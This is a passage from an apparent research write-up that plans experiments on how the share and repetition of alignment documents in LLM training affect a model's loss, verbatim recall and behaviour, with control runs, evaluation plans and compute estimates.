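Within a row, every model trains on the same amounts of alignment text and web text. Only the number of distinct documents and the number of passes change. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* includes the same kind of comparison for mathematics, but measures only loss.

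Moving down a column changes only the share. With 5 million unique tokens, raising the share from 0.2% to 1% increases the number of passes from 20 to 100 and the amount of alignment text from 100 million tokens to 500 million. If behaviour improves, the extra text may have helped enough to hide some harm from repetition. If behaviour gets worse, the developer cannot tell whether a larger share would also do harm with more unique documents.

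A simple formula shows the problem. Suppose a model's score depends on share and repetition as

score = c + a ln h + b ln r

When U and D are fixed, ln r equals ln h plus a constant, so varying the share can measure only the sum a + b. Comparing runs within a row, where h is constant, gives b, and subtracting b from the sum gives a.

Even the full grid leaves one ambiguity. At a fixed share, more passes always mean fewer documents, so b combines the effect of seeing the same words again with the effect of seeing fewer situations. Three more runs, all at a share of 1% and all using text rewritten by the same generator, can separate them:

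| Run | Source documents | Rewritten versions of each | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 million tokens | 1 | 5 million | 100 |
| B | The same 5 million tokens | 5 | 25 million | 20 |
| C | 25 million tokens | 1 | 25 million | 20 |

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of exact repetition. Both use the same situations, generator and amount of alignment text, but B replaces four fifths of the exact repeats with new wording. Comparing B with C isolates the effect of varied content, because both have the same alignment share, number of unique tokens and number of passes, but C covers five times as many source documents. If B does much better than A and about as well as C, rephrasing is enough. If C does better than A but B does not, the developer needs new situations.

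The generator should follow the same instructions in all three runs and keep the documents about the same length. Comparing A with a hundred passes over the original 5 million tokens would then show how much the rewriting itself contributes, for instance by making the documents clearer.

Two control runs would repeat neutral documents as heavily as the alignment corpus, one with 5 million unique tokens for 100 passes and one with 50 million for 10. Documents about AI systems doing routine work would suit this, because they share a subject with the alignment corpus but contain no tests of character. If the neutral documents change the model's choices as much as the alignment documents do, the alignment message is not the cause. If both kinds of documents damage the model's ability to copy names and figures from its prompt, repetition is the likely cause. A run with no inserted text would provide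 the baseline.

A run on fresh human-written text would show whether generated documents are a good substitute for it. One pass at a share of 0.2% needs 100 million tokens, twice the size of the whole corpus, and one pass at 1% needs 500 million. Few developers will have that much. If people wrote the original corpus, the run that makes two passes over all 50 million tokens is a close approximation of the 0.2% run on fresh text.

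### What to measure

Before generating anything, the developer should choose some situations to hold out for testing and set aside every document about them. If documents were set aside at random, a test document could be a near-copy of a training document in different words. Loss on the held-out documents would show whether the model has learned to predict new alignment text, and loss on ordinary web text would show whether it has become worse at predicting other text.

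To test verbatim recall, the developer can give each model the first 50 tokens of a training document and count how many of the following tokens it reproduces. The developer should also run this test on the baseline model, since it may predict some standard phrases correctly. For models trained on rewritten text, the test should cover both the originals and the rewrites used in training.

The 1,503 textbook questions from Tice and colleagues are a convenient first test of behaviour, provided the corpus contains nothing based on them. If a model chooses the misaligned action about 20% of the time, sampling error alone is about one percentage point, so a difference of less than about three points between two models means little. OpenAI's results showed that these questions do not predict written answers or actions, so the experiment also needs open-ended questions and tasks that require the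 model to act. These tasks should be simple, since models of this size may be too weak for realistic tasks with tools. Every model should be tested before and after identical post-training.

Results also vary randomly between runs. When Zhou and colleagues repeated ten configurations with three random seeds each, loss varied by at most 0.0085 within a configuration, but behaviour may vary more. Each seed should use a different random selection of documents, so that one unusually good set does not decide the result. Within a seed, the larger sets should contain the smaller ones, as in Sedova and colleagues' experiments. All runs can share one learning rate, since Zhou and colleagues found that, for a given run length, the best rate hardly depended on the mixture.

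Without the human-written text, the design has twelve runs. At about 1,800 GPU-hours each, they would take roughly as much compute as training one such model from the beginning, and three seeds would triple that. Matched subsampling could reduce the compute by using a quarter of the training tokens and a quarter of each document set, which keeps all the repetition counts the same. Three seeds would then take about 16,000 GPU-hours. But the smallest set would hold only 1.25 million tokens, or about 1,700 documents of the average length in Tice and colleagues' dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that shrinking the source was most misleading when it left the model too little distinct text, so the most informative comparisons should also run at full length.

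Midtraining results may not carry over to pretraining, where the model sees the documents while it is still learning language and has much longer to forget them. Testing this directly would take two complete pretraining runs with alignment documents as 1% of the training tokens, one with 100 passes over the original corpus and one with 20 passes over a fivefold expansion. Together they would use about 40,000 GPU-hours.
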